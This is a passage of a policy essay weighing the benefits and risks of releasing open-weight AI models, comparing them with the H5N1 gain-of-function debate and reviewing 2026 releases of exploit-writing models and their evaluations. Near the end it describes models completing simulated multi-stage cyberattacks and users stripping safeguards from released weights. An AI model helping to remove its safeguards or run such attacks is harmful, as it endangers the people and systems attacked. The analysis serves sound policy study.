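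Claims about what a release does can still go too far. Seger and colleagues distinguish between spreading AI's development, use, profits and governance, and argue that open release helps most with development and least with governance. Training a leading model takes money, computers and data that few organisations have, so people who build on open weights still depend on whoever trains the next model. The original developer also benefits from outsiders' improvements and gains a pool of possible employees who already know its tools. A company that publishes weights makes that decision for everyone, usually without asking them.

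A developer who relies on this argument should therefore be able to say whose control the release would weaken and who could run the model. Other companies and governments may be the only ones able to run the largest models. Releasing those models would still have some value, since twenty independent providers are harder to control than two, but Gladstein's dissident would benefit less than the argument suggests.

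### When power passes to those who misuse it

The police looking for the dissident can download the same model and use it to sort through intercepted messages. Fraudsters can download it too. Anthropic raised related worries in its answer to the industry letter. According to the summary in *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026), chief executive Dario Amodei warned of authoritarian governments with stronger models than those built in the United States, and of models misused for cyberattacks or biological attacks. The company also said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

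Defenders of openness can answer that powerful states already have good models, so a release helps dissidents more than it helps the secret police. This is plausible for China, which has strong developers, but less so for a poor dictatorship or a criminal group. Tse and colleagues point out that the largest open-weight models take a lot of computing power and expertise to run and retrain, which limits misuse mostly to well-resourced groups. But a lone activist would face the same obstacle, so a developer can't fairly count it as reducing the expected harm without also counting it as reducing the expected benefit.

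The reply is strongest where one user could do enormous damage. Spreading power usually protects people because many people can keep a few in check. But if a model helped one person make a dangerous pathogen, a million responsible users would not offset the harm. The case for dispersal is therefore good for assistants that write, translate and organise, but poor for knowledge that could be used to cause a catastrophe. An agent that finds software flaws falls in between, because defenders can use the same ability to fix them.

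Developers can sometimes keep the political benefits of an open release while removing dangerous knowledge from the model. A dissident does not need a model that knows virology, and filtering the training data seems to remove much of that knowledge without making the model worse at other things. Tse and colleagues warn that filtering is only a partial defence, because a user can still give the model dangerous information later. But it would preserve nearly all of the political benefit, so a developer who defends an unfiltered release on political grounds should explain why they did not filter the data.

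### How official documents compared benefits and risks

Seger and colleagues did the most careful early comparison of the benefits and risks of open release. For each claimed benefit, they asked how far it carried over from open-source software to AI and what else could provide it. They judged that the benefits had clearly outweighed the risks up to 2023, but expected that some future models would be too risky to open, at least at first. If a model posed serious threats and the benefits did not outweigh them, they wanted developers to choose another kind of release by default. They did not say how large the benefits would have to be to outweigh such threats.

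The US government reached a less definite conclusion the next year. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), used one test for both benefits and risks. To count as marginal, an effect had to be greater than that of the same kind of model with closed weights, of other technologies such as search engines or smaller AI models, and of open-weight models already in circulation. The test is demanding and fair, because it doesn't let either side count effects that would have happened anyway.

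In *Uncertainty in Future Risks and Benefits*, NTIA found that it could not apply the test with any confidence, because models were changing too fast to tell whether open ones brought more marginal risks than benefits or the reverse. It considered the evidence too weak to justify restrictions or to rule them out for good, and recommended that the government monitor the risks. In practice, this left developers free to release open models. NTIA also warned that evidence of a serious risk might arrive only after somebody had released the model, which is also true of evidence for most benefits.

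Meta (2025) set firmer rules in its Frontier AI Framework. The company imagined specific attacks that could lead to a catastrophe and assessed how much a model would help an attacker. Meta would stop development if the attack could not happen without the model and the company could not reduce the risk. It would not release a model that gave significant help, but it could release one that gave less. The rules covered only outcomes that were plausible, catastrophic, impossible with existing tools, and either immediate or irreparable.

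The framework also has a short section on benefits, but it contains no rule. Meta explained that quantifying benefits is "an imperfect science", because they emerge slowly and people disagree about their importance. That is true of risks as well. In a footnote, the company admitted that nobody could yet give definitive numbers for uplift, so senior staff would decide whether it was significant. Meta still set a limit on risk, so poor measurement cannot explain why it set no minimum for benefits.

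In April 2026 Meta replaced these rules with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. A model now needs only to "substantially contribute" to an attack to count as high-risk, so the rules should cover more models. But "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations", so Meta can release such a model once it judges its safeguards sufficient. That condition should be hard to meet for an open-weight release, because users can remove so many safeguards. The section on benefits barely changed. Meta now also promises a public report on each release. Özcan and colleagues had criticised it for releasing the weights of its most advanced models in 2025 without publishing an assessment under its own framework.

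The framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026 is the only one of these written specifically for frontier open-weight models. They ask developers to consider where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after skilled people have modified it, and how much harm society can absorb. A model crosses the line when the first three together outpace the fourth. The result places it in one of three zones:

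| Zone | Finding | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even for copies whose safeguards someone has removed | Publish the weights with documentation, and follow reports of their effects |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only if the developer and hosting sites take protective measures | Release in stages, to vetted users or for approved purposes, or offer a hosted service while deciding about the weights |
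| Red | The model crosses a red line, for instance on biological weapons or cyberattacks | Suspend or postpone release |

The green test is stricter than it may look, because a developer has to judge the model that a hostile expert could make from the weights. The yellow zone covers the kind of gradual opening that Z.AI used for GLM-5.3. The red zone has a gap, because a developer cannot withdraw a model that is found to belong there after publication. Hosting sites and defenders then have to limit the damage.

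Tse and colleagues describe the benefits of openness at length and tell developers to compare the added risk with the added benefit. But a model doesn't need any particular benefit to enter the green zone, and no benefit is large enough to move it there directly. The one indirect route is for open models to help defenders make society more resilient, so that it can tolerate more risk. They add that this reduces the overall risk only if the defences spread faster than the models improve and reach attackers.

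None of these documents sets a threshold for benefits. Meta set thresholds for risk, as did Tse and colleagues, and NTIA recommended that the government develop some. Seger and colleagues called for detailed release standards based on risk.

This difference seems reasonable for a harmless model. People don't normally have to prove that something is useful before they publish it, and requiring it would suppress a lot of good work. The difference is harder to defend in the yellow zone, where the developer is asking strangers to accept some danger in return for a benefit that nobody has had to specify.

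### Commercial interests

Almost everyone who argues about open weights stands to gain or lose money. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models whose weights they keep private, and both are preparing to go public. Cheap open models could reduce their profits, so Anthropic's warnings suit its business. Axios notes that restrictions could also hurt these companies by making AI more expensive and slowing its adoption.

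Chip makers, by contrast, have an incentive to support open models. NVIDIA gains whenever someone runs a model on its chips, whoever trained it. It promoted the industry letter and started an alliance in support of open models, and Gladstein reports that it has also acquired Hugging Face. Cloud companies can rent out computers to run open models, and software companies can use the models to build products at lower cost. OpenClaw also signed the letter.

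None of the first 25 companies to sign a letter supporting open-weight models sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. Google and OpenAI signed within days. Their support is somewhat more persuasive because open models compete with their own, but signing did not oblige them to release anything. The letter's most credible passage may be its admission that developers lose control of weights after release, since most signatories would have preferred this not to be true.

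Developers of open-weight models have their own interests in releasing them. Özcan and colleagues observe that a company may give away a model to make its capabilities cheap and raise demand for the company's other products. Meta, which sells advertising, presented open release as essential to American leadership, an argument likely to appeal to a government that might otherwise restrict such releases.

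Z.AI helped to write the framework for judging models like its own. The framework recommends lower danger thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones, which makes open-weight models harder to release, so it doesn't only serve Z.AI's interests. But the lack of a threshold for benefits does suit Z.AI, as it suits Meta, because either company can publish a model that passes its risk test without showing that anyone will be better off.

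## How were benefits and risks weighed in the gain-of-function debate?

Meta and Z.AI set no minimum for the benefits of a release, but some biologists have had to meet one to get funding. In 2013, after two experiments had made a dangerous virus more contagious, the US health department decided to fund certain bird flu experiments only if they addressed a question important to public health and no safer method could answer it. The rule did not end the argument about the two earlier experiments.

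### Two experiments on bird flu

In 2011 Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison each submitted a paper about H5N1, a bird flu virus. People sometimes caught H5N1 from birds, but it did not spread easily from person to person. *Dual-use decision making* reports that 59% of the people known to have caught it had died. Both teams altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans.

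Supporters expected that people who monitor flu in birds could watch for similar mutations and give early warning, and that manufacturers could prepare vaccines against the strains most likely to cause a pandemic. Opponents feared that the altered virus would escape from a laboratory, or that someone would use the papers to make a weapon.

These claims were all speculative, and much depended on whether nature would produce such a virus anyway. *A Plea for Caution*, written in 2012, argued that the research's benefit was limited and depended on an unlikely event, while its potential harm was enormous and depended on a fairly likely one. In January 2013, flu researchers including Fouchier and Kawaoka declared that the benefits outweighed the risks because such a virus might emerge naturally. They had some evidence for this, since *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* notes that all the mutations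 in Fouchier's virus already existed in wild strains, though no single strain had them all. But the natural threat was only a reason to study flu, and to justify these experiments, supporters also had to show that the results would make a natural pandemic less likely or less deadly.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, first recommended that the journals leave out key details. In March 2012 it reviewed revised versions and supported publication. Flu researchers had meanwhile agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. In *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, Shinomiya, Minari and colleagues (2022) call the researchers' reasons for ending the pause hasty.

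The health department's 2013 rule set seven conditions for funding experiments of this type on H5N1. The virus had to be one that could evolve naturally, the question had to matter greatly to public health, and there had to be no feasible way to address the same scientific question with less risk. Researchers also had to expect to share the results widely. The other conditions covered safety, security and oversight. Applicants didn't have to estimate the size or likelihood of the benefit.

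### The case for safer alternatives

The epidemiologists Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) made the most detailed case against the research in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. They started from the Nuremberg Code, a set of rules written after the Second World War for experiments on people. Under the Code, the risk of an experiment must not exceed the humanitarian importance of the problem, and researchers should not run it if other methods could produce the same useful results. They argued that these rules should apply even more strongly when an experiment endangers the general public. This seems right, because the public, unlike a volunteer, has not agreed to take part.

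Their next premise was that the risk is substantial. They estimated that US laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four levels, have two laboratory infections per 1,000 laboratory-years. Ten such laboratories working for ten years would add up to 100 laboratory-years, so the chance of at least one infection is

1 − (1 − 0.002)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

By one estimate, a flu infection caught in a laboratory would have at least a 10% chance of spreading extensively. Simple models put the chance of an outbreak from such an infection between 5% and 60%. Multiplying the 18% chance of a laboratory infection by the models' range gives a chance of roughly 1–11% that the programme would start an outbreak within ten years. Even the lower end is alarming if the outbreak could become a pandemic.

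They then argued that the promised benefits were unlikely. Between 2008 and 2013, countries reported more than 1,580 outbreaks of highly dangerous bird flu, involving over 5 million birds. One of the main public databases received only about 1,400 H5N1 sequences from birds in that time, and most were over eight months old when they became available. A list of worrying mutations would not help much if samples arrived too late or if nobody acted on them. Another bird flu virus, H7N9, had already infected people and spread through the air between ferrets, yet most of China's live bird markets stayed open.

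The effect of a mutation depends on the rest of the virus's genes, so a mutation that helps one strain infect mammals may do nothing in another. This makes it hard to predict from a list of mutations which wild strain will become dangerous. A vaccine prepared against a laboratory strain may also not match the strain that eventually emerges. Vaccine developers had pointed out that many vaccines, perhaps all, were made without a detailed understanding of how the disease spreads.

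Lipsitch and Galvani's last premise was that safer research would do more good. Scientists can model flu proteins on a computer, test single proteins instead of whole viruses, compare human and bird strains, or work on a vaccine that protects against many kinds of flu. Much of this research costs less and covers more variants. Lipsitch and Galvani concluded that the government should require a quantitative analysis of risks and benefits before any more of the flu experiments, and expected it to show that they were unjustifiable. But they accepted that scientists would eventually need whole viruses to understand fully how flu spreads between people.

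Whether a safer alternative exists depends on what it has to replace. Under the 2013 rule, an alternative had to answer the same scientific question. It's hard to find out whether H5N1 can evolve to spread between mammals without an experiment much like Fouchier's. Lipsitch and Galvani instead looked for alternatives that would achieve the same public health benefit. A better vaccine would count if the aim is fewer deaths from flu, even though scientists would learn nothing from it about H5N1's evolution. Their standard is better for judging a risk to the public, because the public bears that risk for the sake of its health. A researcher who wants the knowledge for its own sake can reasonably object that this standard undervalues basic science.

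### How virologists replied

Selgelid (2016) reports in *Gain-of-Function Research* that Fouchier answered safety concerns by saying his institution had reviewed and approved the work. Others argued that extra precautions, such as vaccinating staff against H5N1, made his laboratory about as safe as one at the highest biosafety level. Anthony Fauci, who led the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, judged that the scientists had worked under the safest conditions.

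If Fouchier's reply was right, Lipsitch and Galvani's infection rate was too high for his laboratory. Cutting the rate to a tenth would lower the chance that the ten-laboratory programme causes an outbreak to about 0.1–1.2%. The reply does less to address the danger from publication, because others could repeat Fouchier's work in a less careful laboratory without his precautions.

*Influenza Gain-of-Function Experiments* (Schultz-Cherry, Webby and colleagues, 2014), written by flu experts from several World Health Organization centres, described how the research helps them recommend vaccine viruses. Schultz-Cherry gave the example of an outbreak in Cambodia, where the virus had genetic markers that gain-of-function experiments had linked to easier spread between ferrets. Finding those markers tipped the decision towards developing a vaccine. This is good evidence of a kind the debate usually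 lacked, because it connects an experiment to an actual decision. It also counts against the claim that nobody would act on a genetic warning. It doesn't show that the vaccine saved anyone, or that the virus would have spread as easily between people.

Other exchanges produced less evidence. In October 2013, the European Society for Virology wrote to the president of the European Commission to defend the research for its potential benefits. Two months later, 56 scientists wrote to dispute many of those benefits and ask for a formal analysis. *Biosecurity in Emerging Life Sciences Technologies, a Canadian Public Health Perspective* observes that such an analysis may be "largely hypothetical" without concrete data.

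Several accidents then made safety assurances less convincing. In 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that about 75 staff might have been exposed to live anthrax. The agency had also shipped a mild flu virus contaminated with H5N1, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a government laboratory. These accidents showed that even leading laboratories could make serious mistakes, though none involved a gain-of-function virus. In October 2014 the White House paused funding for experiments that might reasonably be expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals.

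### What Gryphon measured and what it described

During the pause, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) hired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to compare the risks and benefits. CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate* put the contract at $1.1 million. The study's leader, Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, summarised the results for NSABB. Gryphon compared the risks of altered viruses with those of natural ones, and the benefits of the research with those of alternative methods. In other words, it set out to measure marginal risk and marginal benefit. It went about the parts of this task very differently:

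| Subject | Evidence | Form of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory accidents | Accident reports, interviews and models of outbreaks | Numbers showing how each altered trait changes the risk |
| Theft and attacks on laboratories | Past incidents and the same outbreak models | How often such acts would have to happen to match the risk from accidents |
| Misuse of published findings | A review of which methods were already public | A judgement of how much new danger remained |
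| Benefits | Published arguments and interviews with researchers and vaccine and drug developers | Descriptions of each benefit and whether other methods could provide it |

Gryphon calculated the risk from accidents by multiplying the chance of an infection outside containment, the chance that the outbreak would escape local control, and the harm of a global outbreak. It found that only a small minority of accidents with the most contagious flu viruses would start a local outbreak, and only a minority of those outbreaks would lead to a pandemic. But a strain as contagious as past pandemic flu that killed at least 5% of the people it infected would be riskier than any known natural strain. Theft also deserved more attention than it usually got, because one covert infection of someone outside the laboratory every 50–200 years would match the risk from accidents.

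These numbers involved a fair amount of guesswork. Casagrande acknowledged that nobody could convert easier spread between ferrets into a specific rate of spread among people in a city. Most of the results also compared viruses with each other, so they could show that one experiment was riskier than another but not that either was too risky.

Gryphon assessed the benefits only qualitatively. NSABB had asked how probable they were, but Casagrande, Meyer and Berger (2015) explained in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research Progress Update* that instead of giving probabilities, they would describe the barriers between each experiment and its benefit, such as the need for regulators to approve a new vaccine virus.

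As a result, a reader could learn that an experiment made a pandemic more likely and also helped scientists assess new viruses, but not whether that help was large enough to justify the risk. Both sides could exploit this gap. Opponents could cite a number for the risk and point out that the benefit had none, while supporters could defend a benefit that no calculation would ever show to be too small.

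In *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017) call the debate's weighing of benefits against risks an "apples-to-oranges" comparison. They think this was hard to avoid because analysts can list the steps by which a virus might escape but often can't list what a new line of research might discover. For example, critics complained that the scientists who rebuilt the 1918 flu virus had promised only vague benefits, but those scientists later reported that their work had perhaps helped manage the 2009 flu pandemic.

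This explains the lack of numbers for basic research, but not for more specific benefits, such as getting a vaccine to people sooner. Gryphon estimated deaths from a global outbreak with a model that the US government used to test how well different responses would limit one. It could have used the same model to estimate how many more deaths a vaccine would prevent if it arrived a month earlier. The chance that a particular experiment would speed up a vaccine by a month would still have been a guess, but readers could have seen how optimistic that guess had to be for the benefit to outweigh the risk.

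Even without numbers, the assessment showed that the largest benefits and the largest risks often came from different experiments. Making vaccine viruses grow better was "uniquely critical" for producing enough flu vaccine. Experiments that made bird flu more contagious could greatly increase the risk, and their main benefit was to inform decisions about which viruses to prepare for. Other data contributed more to those decisions, although gain-of-function results were particularly helpful when a virus first emerged. The vaccine benefits of other gain-of-function research therefore couldn't justify Fouchier's experiment.

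Gryphon also found that publishing new flu experiments added little danger, because scientists had already published methods for producing the traits that caused concern. This is correct as a measure of marginal risk, but each publication lowers the measured risk of the next one, so a field can become much more dangerous through a series of steps that each look harmless. The argument that an agent framework adds little risk because the models are already public has the same weakness.

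Farquhar and colleagues proposed a way to decide without putting numbers on the benefits. Risk experts or insurers would put a price on the danger, and the researcher would include it in the cost of the grant. Reviewers would then decide, as they usually do, whether the science was worth the money. Suppose a pandemic would cost $1 trillion and the ten-laboratory programme had a 1% chance of starting one over ten years. The expected damage would be $10 billion, or $100 million per laboratory per year. Gryphon found that the US groups likely to do this research received a median of $1.5 million a year from the government. Almost no reviewer would approve the work if it cost an extra $100 million a year, and even a risk a hundred times smaller would add $1 million a year to each laboratory's costs.

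The proposal would at least make researchers pay for a danger they now impose on others for free. But it leaves reviewers to judge the benefits, and they are used to assessing scientific merit rather than how many lives a project will save. Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge that no insurer could cover the full cost of a global pandemic, so the law might have to cap the researcher's liability.

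### Rules written without a measure of benefit

In May 2016, NSABB recommended extra review only for the small subset of gain-of-function research that could produce a virus both highly contagious and highly deadly. It also concluded that some studies should not go ahead because their benefits would not justify their risks, but it left reviewers to identify them case by case.

In an analysis that NIH commissioned for this process, Selgelid proposed eight considerations for judging a study, including the importance of the question, the chance of an answer, the availability of safer research, the fair sharing of risks and the quality of the evidence. A study could do better or worse on each, and Selgelid rejected a checklist that would require it to satisfy every condition. Decisions should also reflect how much risk the public is willing to take. A study would then fall somewhere on a scale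 from clearly acceptable to clearly unacceptable.

A scale is more realistic than a checklist. Under the 2013 rule, a researcher might have had to abandon a valuable study because a slightly safer but much less informative alternative existed, whereas Selgelid would let reviewers weigh the added safety against the lost information. The disadvantage of a scale is that a strong score on one consideration can hide a weak score on another. Reviewers could approve an experiment because its question is very important, despite poor evidence that it would answer that question, and promises of benefit are most tempting when the question is important.

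Shinomiya and colleagues report that Nicholas Evans, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, warned a 2014 National Academy of Sciences workshop that people might hold "incommensurate values" about public health, innovation and security. Such values cannot be measured on a common scale, which complicates any search for alternative experiments. If a safer study produces better vaccines but less knowledge about evolution, a health official would consider it a good substitute, but an evolutionary biologist would consider it a poor one. More data about the original study or its substitute would not settle their disagreement.

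In January 2017, the White House issued guidance based largely on NSABB's recommendations. The health department adopted its own framework in December, and NIH ended the funding pause. Under the framework, a department-level group reviewed the risks, the benefits and the researchers' ability to work safely. In 2024, the government combined this oversight and its older rules on dual-use research in a single policy.

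### Looking for the benefits afterwards

Several years after the experiments, Adam, Magee and colleagues (2017) argued in *Does influenza pandemic preparedness and mitigation require gain‐of‐function research?* that the benefits had "yet to materialize". After the COVID-19 pandemic began, Shinomiya and colleagues concluded that nobody had adequately verified what research had been done on enhanced pandemic viruses or what good had come of it.

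Shinomiya and colleagues found no evidence that gain-of-function research had helped to predict which strains would spread or to choose vaccine strains. Scientists designed the genetic sequence for an mRNA vaccine within days of receiving the SARS-CoV-2 genome, using technology that had taken decades to develop. Gain-of-function research had shown that some bat coronaviruses could infect human cells, but Shinomiya and colleagues thought scientists could have predicted this by other means.

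This is decent evidence that gain-of-function research was not essential to the fastest part of the response, but weaker evidence that the research was useless. The funding pause had ended less than three years before the pandemic, and Shinomiya and colleagues noted that the SARS virus used in earlier work differed from the one that caused COVID-19. We also can't infer much from a coronavirus pandemic about whether experiments on H5N1 would help in an H5N1 pandemic.

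GAO, Congress's audit office, interviewed eight experts for *High Risk Research* (2026). Seven agreed that the research had advanced scientific knowledge, but the eight split evenly on whether it had helped produce vaccines and treatments. One said scientists had used it to grow the COVID-19 virus quickly and test whether a vaccine worked. Another said it had no practical benefit because developers respond to diseases found in nature. Part of the disagreement was about what should count as a benefit, since some sources credited the research for adding to general knowledge and others only for results that led directly to a product.

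The evidence of harm was also inconclusive. None of the sources GAO reviewed identified an outbreak that definitely came from this research. One of the eight experts said it had caused the COVID-19 pandemic "beyond a reasonable doubt", while the others identified no definite case. The research has caused no known disaster unless it caused that pandemic, in which case its record is terrible. Almost fifteen years after Fouchier and Kawaoka submitted their papers, better data had not settled the dispute over the benefits or the harms. Of the 11 journal articles and similar publications that GAO found relevant, seven were commentaries and only two were research articles.

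### The ban of 2026

The US government acted without waiting for better evidence. In May 2025 Executive Order 14292 called for a stricter policy and a halt to funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. NIH suspended funding the following month. On 20 July 2026 the government issued a policy that prohibits federal funding for such research (United States Government, 2026). The policy gave agencies up to 180 days to publish their instructions, and the suspension continues until those instructions and the new review system are in place.

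The policy covers experiments that seek one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more contagious, or have a substantial risk of producing one, if they could also seriously harm society. Research that merely has the potential to do this can be funded only after an independent body confirms that it isn't banned. The researcher and institution must submit a full assessment of risks and benefits and a plan to keep the project from becoming prohibited research.

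Under the policy, some research should not happen "in any circumstance" because its benefits do not outweigh its risks. Yet a footnote to the definition of prohibited research calls for weighing the potential benefit of work that contributes to medical treatments and vaccines. A large benefit may therefore help keep a project outside the ban, but the policy doesn't specify how large it must be. Agencies can also request a faster review when the benefits exceed the risks and the research is either necessary in a declared emergency or critical to national security.

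The standard for harm is somewhat clearer. Research has the potential for a dangerous outcome only if relevant experts generally expect that outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are possible but highly unlikely. There is no similar definition of how likely a benefit must be. A virologist may have to show a benefit without knowing how much would be enough, whereas Meta does not require one.

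### What carries over to AI agents

Viruses differ from agents mainly in that they spread by themselves. One infected worker could start a pandemic, and manufacturers would need at least six months to supply a vaccine. A published agent usually does harm only when somebody runs it, so the damage depends much more on how many people misuse it and how well their targets defend themselves. A flaw-finding agent could help someone write a program that spreads from computer to computer, but defenders can often repair software within days. Lipsitch and Galvani's strict standard is therefore a poor fit for an agent that sorts email, but it fits well if an agent or open-weight model would help somebody create a dangerous virus, because the possible harm is the same.

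Gain-of-function research also takes place in relatively few laboratories. Gryphon estimated that about 40 US groups had the ability and interest to do it, and that the country had roughly 300 laboratories at biosafety level 3 and fewer than ten at level 4. Regulators can inspect that many laboratories. People have copied OpenClaw's code tens of thousands of times on GitHub alone, and no agency could check how each copy is used.

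Public funding gave the US government a quick way to stop the research. It could pause grants without passing a law, and it could bar an institution that broke the 2026 policy from federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The policy applies only to work at institutions that take federal money, and the government acknowledges that it needs further legislation to stop privately funded research. Governments can also put conditions on the AI research they fund, including university projects and contests such as DARPA's, but these conditions would not reach most leading AI companies, which build agents with private money.

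The 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational biology unless certain foreign countries or institutions are involved, though it sets up a group to monitor research that combines biology with AI. The policy might therefore not restrict an open-weight model that designs new biological agents, but it would apply as soon as someone proposed to use federal money to make one of those designs.

Biologists can decide separately whether to do an experiment and whether to publish it. The two decisions need different safeguards, because an experiment can cause an accident even if it is never published, and publication can help someone outside the laboratory do harm. Safeguards on publication have rarely stopped anything. Farquhar and colleagues cite a 2012 survey of 127 life sciences journals in which none reported rejecting a paper on security grounds. AI developers face both risks too. OpenAI's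 accidental attack on Hugging Face shows that a system can do harm without being released.

Publishing an open-weight model gives people much more than a scientific paper does, because anyone who downloads the model has the model itself, while a reader of a paper about a virus still needs a laboratory, materials and a lot of skill to make the virus. The closest parallel to NSABB's original advice on the H5N1 papers is De Wachter and colleagues' decision to describe their flaw-finding system but withhold its code.

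Of the gain-of-function requirements, the one to look for a safer route applies best to agent releases, provided that the developer defines the benefit properly. If the team with the flaw-finding agent defines the benefit as publishing an open agent, it rules out every alternative to publication. A team that aims to reduce break-ins has to compare publication with repairing flaws itself, lending the agent to vetted maintainers, or running it for them as a service.

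The team also has much less reason than a virologist to leave the benefits unmeasured. A virologist can't set up a pandemic to test whether an experiment improved the response, but the team can run its agent on a hundred open-source projects and count how many flaws the maintainers repair. It could give another hundred projects the same help through a monitored service. If maintainers repaired about as many flaws in both groups, publication would need some other justification.

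## What happened when models that can write cyber exploits were released in 2026?

In 2026 Anthropic and Z.AI each built a model that could write working exploits with little human help. Anthropic reserved its model for vetted defenders, and Z.AI published its model's weights. People had predicted what would follow from each choice, and the rest of the year was a rough test of those predictions. Predictions about software can be proven wrong within months, whereas virologists may wait decades for the pandemic that would test theirs.

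### Time for some defenders, access for all

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. In an Anthropic post, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) call it the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. Anthropic expected other models to gain this ability soon, which would make damaging attacks much easier. It therefore offered Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The promised benefit was time for them to find and repair flaws in critical software before attackers had anything similar.

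OpenAI soon had a model comparable to Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, and restricted it less. The UK AI Security Institute tested both models on very hard tasks, such as finding flaws and running code to exploit them. GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Today. GPT-5.5 also completed a simulated 32-stage cyberattack on a company in two of ten attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that the institute thought such gains were not limited to one family of models. If OpenAI's safeguards blocked security workers' requests, the workers could prove their identity to have the safeguards relaxed, according to Lawfare, a site on law and national security.

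Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It had trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. The model became good enough at attacking software that the company held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reported that only selected partners and verified users could use the most sensitive functions during that time. The company then published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets people use and change them with almost no conditions.

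Z.AI promised defenders access. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* quotes the company's argument that an open world "must also have an open shield". Z.AI offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers and published a list of flaws its models had already found. It also acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model once they had the weights.

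Anthropic's promise is worth little if defenders repair few flaws before a rival model appears, and defenders outside the programme gain nothing until they install the repairs. Z.AI's promise depends on whether the defenders who gain access have time to use it, and whether attackers use it faster. Z.AI could have run the scans it offered on its own servers without publishing the weights, so they don't count as a marginal benefit of open release.

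### What people predicted

Some of the warnings in April were very strong. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos Preview fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the model would show attackers previously unknown flaws in nearly all software and cause chaos. Anthropic said that the fallout "could be severe" once such capabilities spread. Lambert (2026) collected these statements in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* to check what people had really claimed.

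The predictions of disaster are hard to score because nobody said how much damage would count as a disaster or how soon it would come, and a claim that something "could be severe" fits almost any outcome. In *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, Chmura (2026) forecast on 28 April that over the following months attackers would probably exploit more flaws that were publicly known but that users had not yet patched. This forecast is more useful because it includes a mechanism and a rough period, although it doesn't include the size of the increase.

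In July, Saxe (2026) predicted in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that wide access to these models could favour defenders, because they outnumber attackers, have far more computing power and can check software before releasing it. Skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation, so AI adds less to what they can do. Saxe also pointed out that AI able to write convincing scam messages had been available for years without transforming crime.

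Most of this supports wide access to monitored models, which Saxe also recommended. It is a weaker argument for open weights, because Saxe expected attackers to prefer models that no company monitors. In another essay, *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe described how criminals could privately run teams of hacking agents that work through each stage of a break-in. Saxe argued for publishing more American weights because of the danger of leaving the open-weight market to others.

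A third position was that the choice hardly mattered. A June column on Lawfare argued that keeping dangerous models away from criminals was "an unwinnable battle", and that governments should prepare for a world in which anyone could run a Mythos-level model on a desktop computer. If criminals would get these models anyway, the damage would depend mostly on how well organisations had prepared.

### What GLM-5.3 could do in tests

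Fasano and colleagues compared how well GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview build exploits. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. If Mythos Preview also had 410 attempts, the success rates were about 12% and 14%, and a gap that small could easily be chance. Both models failed most of the time, but an attacker can usually try again. Anthropic also found that GLM-5.3's safeguards were weak.

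Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings, but testers with no model to sell also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates models, rated it the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks in an assessment published on 17 September. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

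The security company Irregular tested whole attacks instead of single exploits. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, though behind the leading closed ones. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reached a similar conclusion from a wider set of tests. Counting an attack as complete after a single success makes sense if the attacker can retry unnoticed, but it overstates the danger if the target would detect the failed attempts and respond.

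The speed of the improvement also matters for release decisions. Z.AI published GLM-5.2 in June, and in July CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged it about as capable at cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 uses the same base model, and all its gains come from further training. Other groups with enough computers and expertise could therefore have tried similar training on the GLM-5.2 weights. A developer who judged GLM-5.2 only by what it could do in June would have missed much of what its weights made possible.

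### Epoch AI's attack on Firefox

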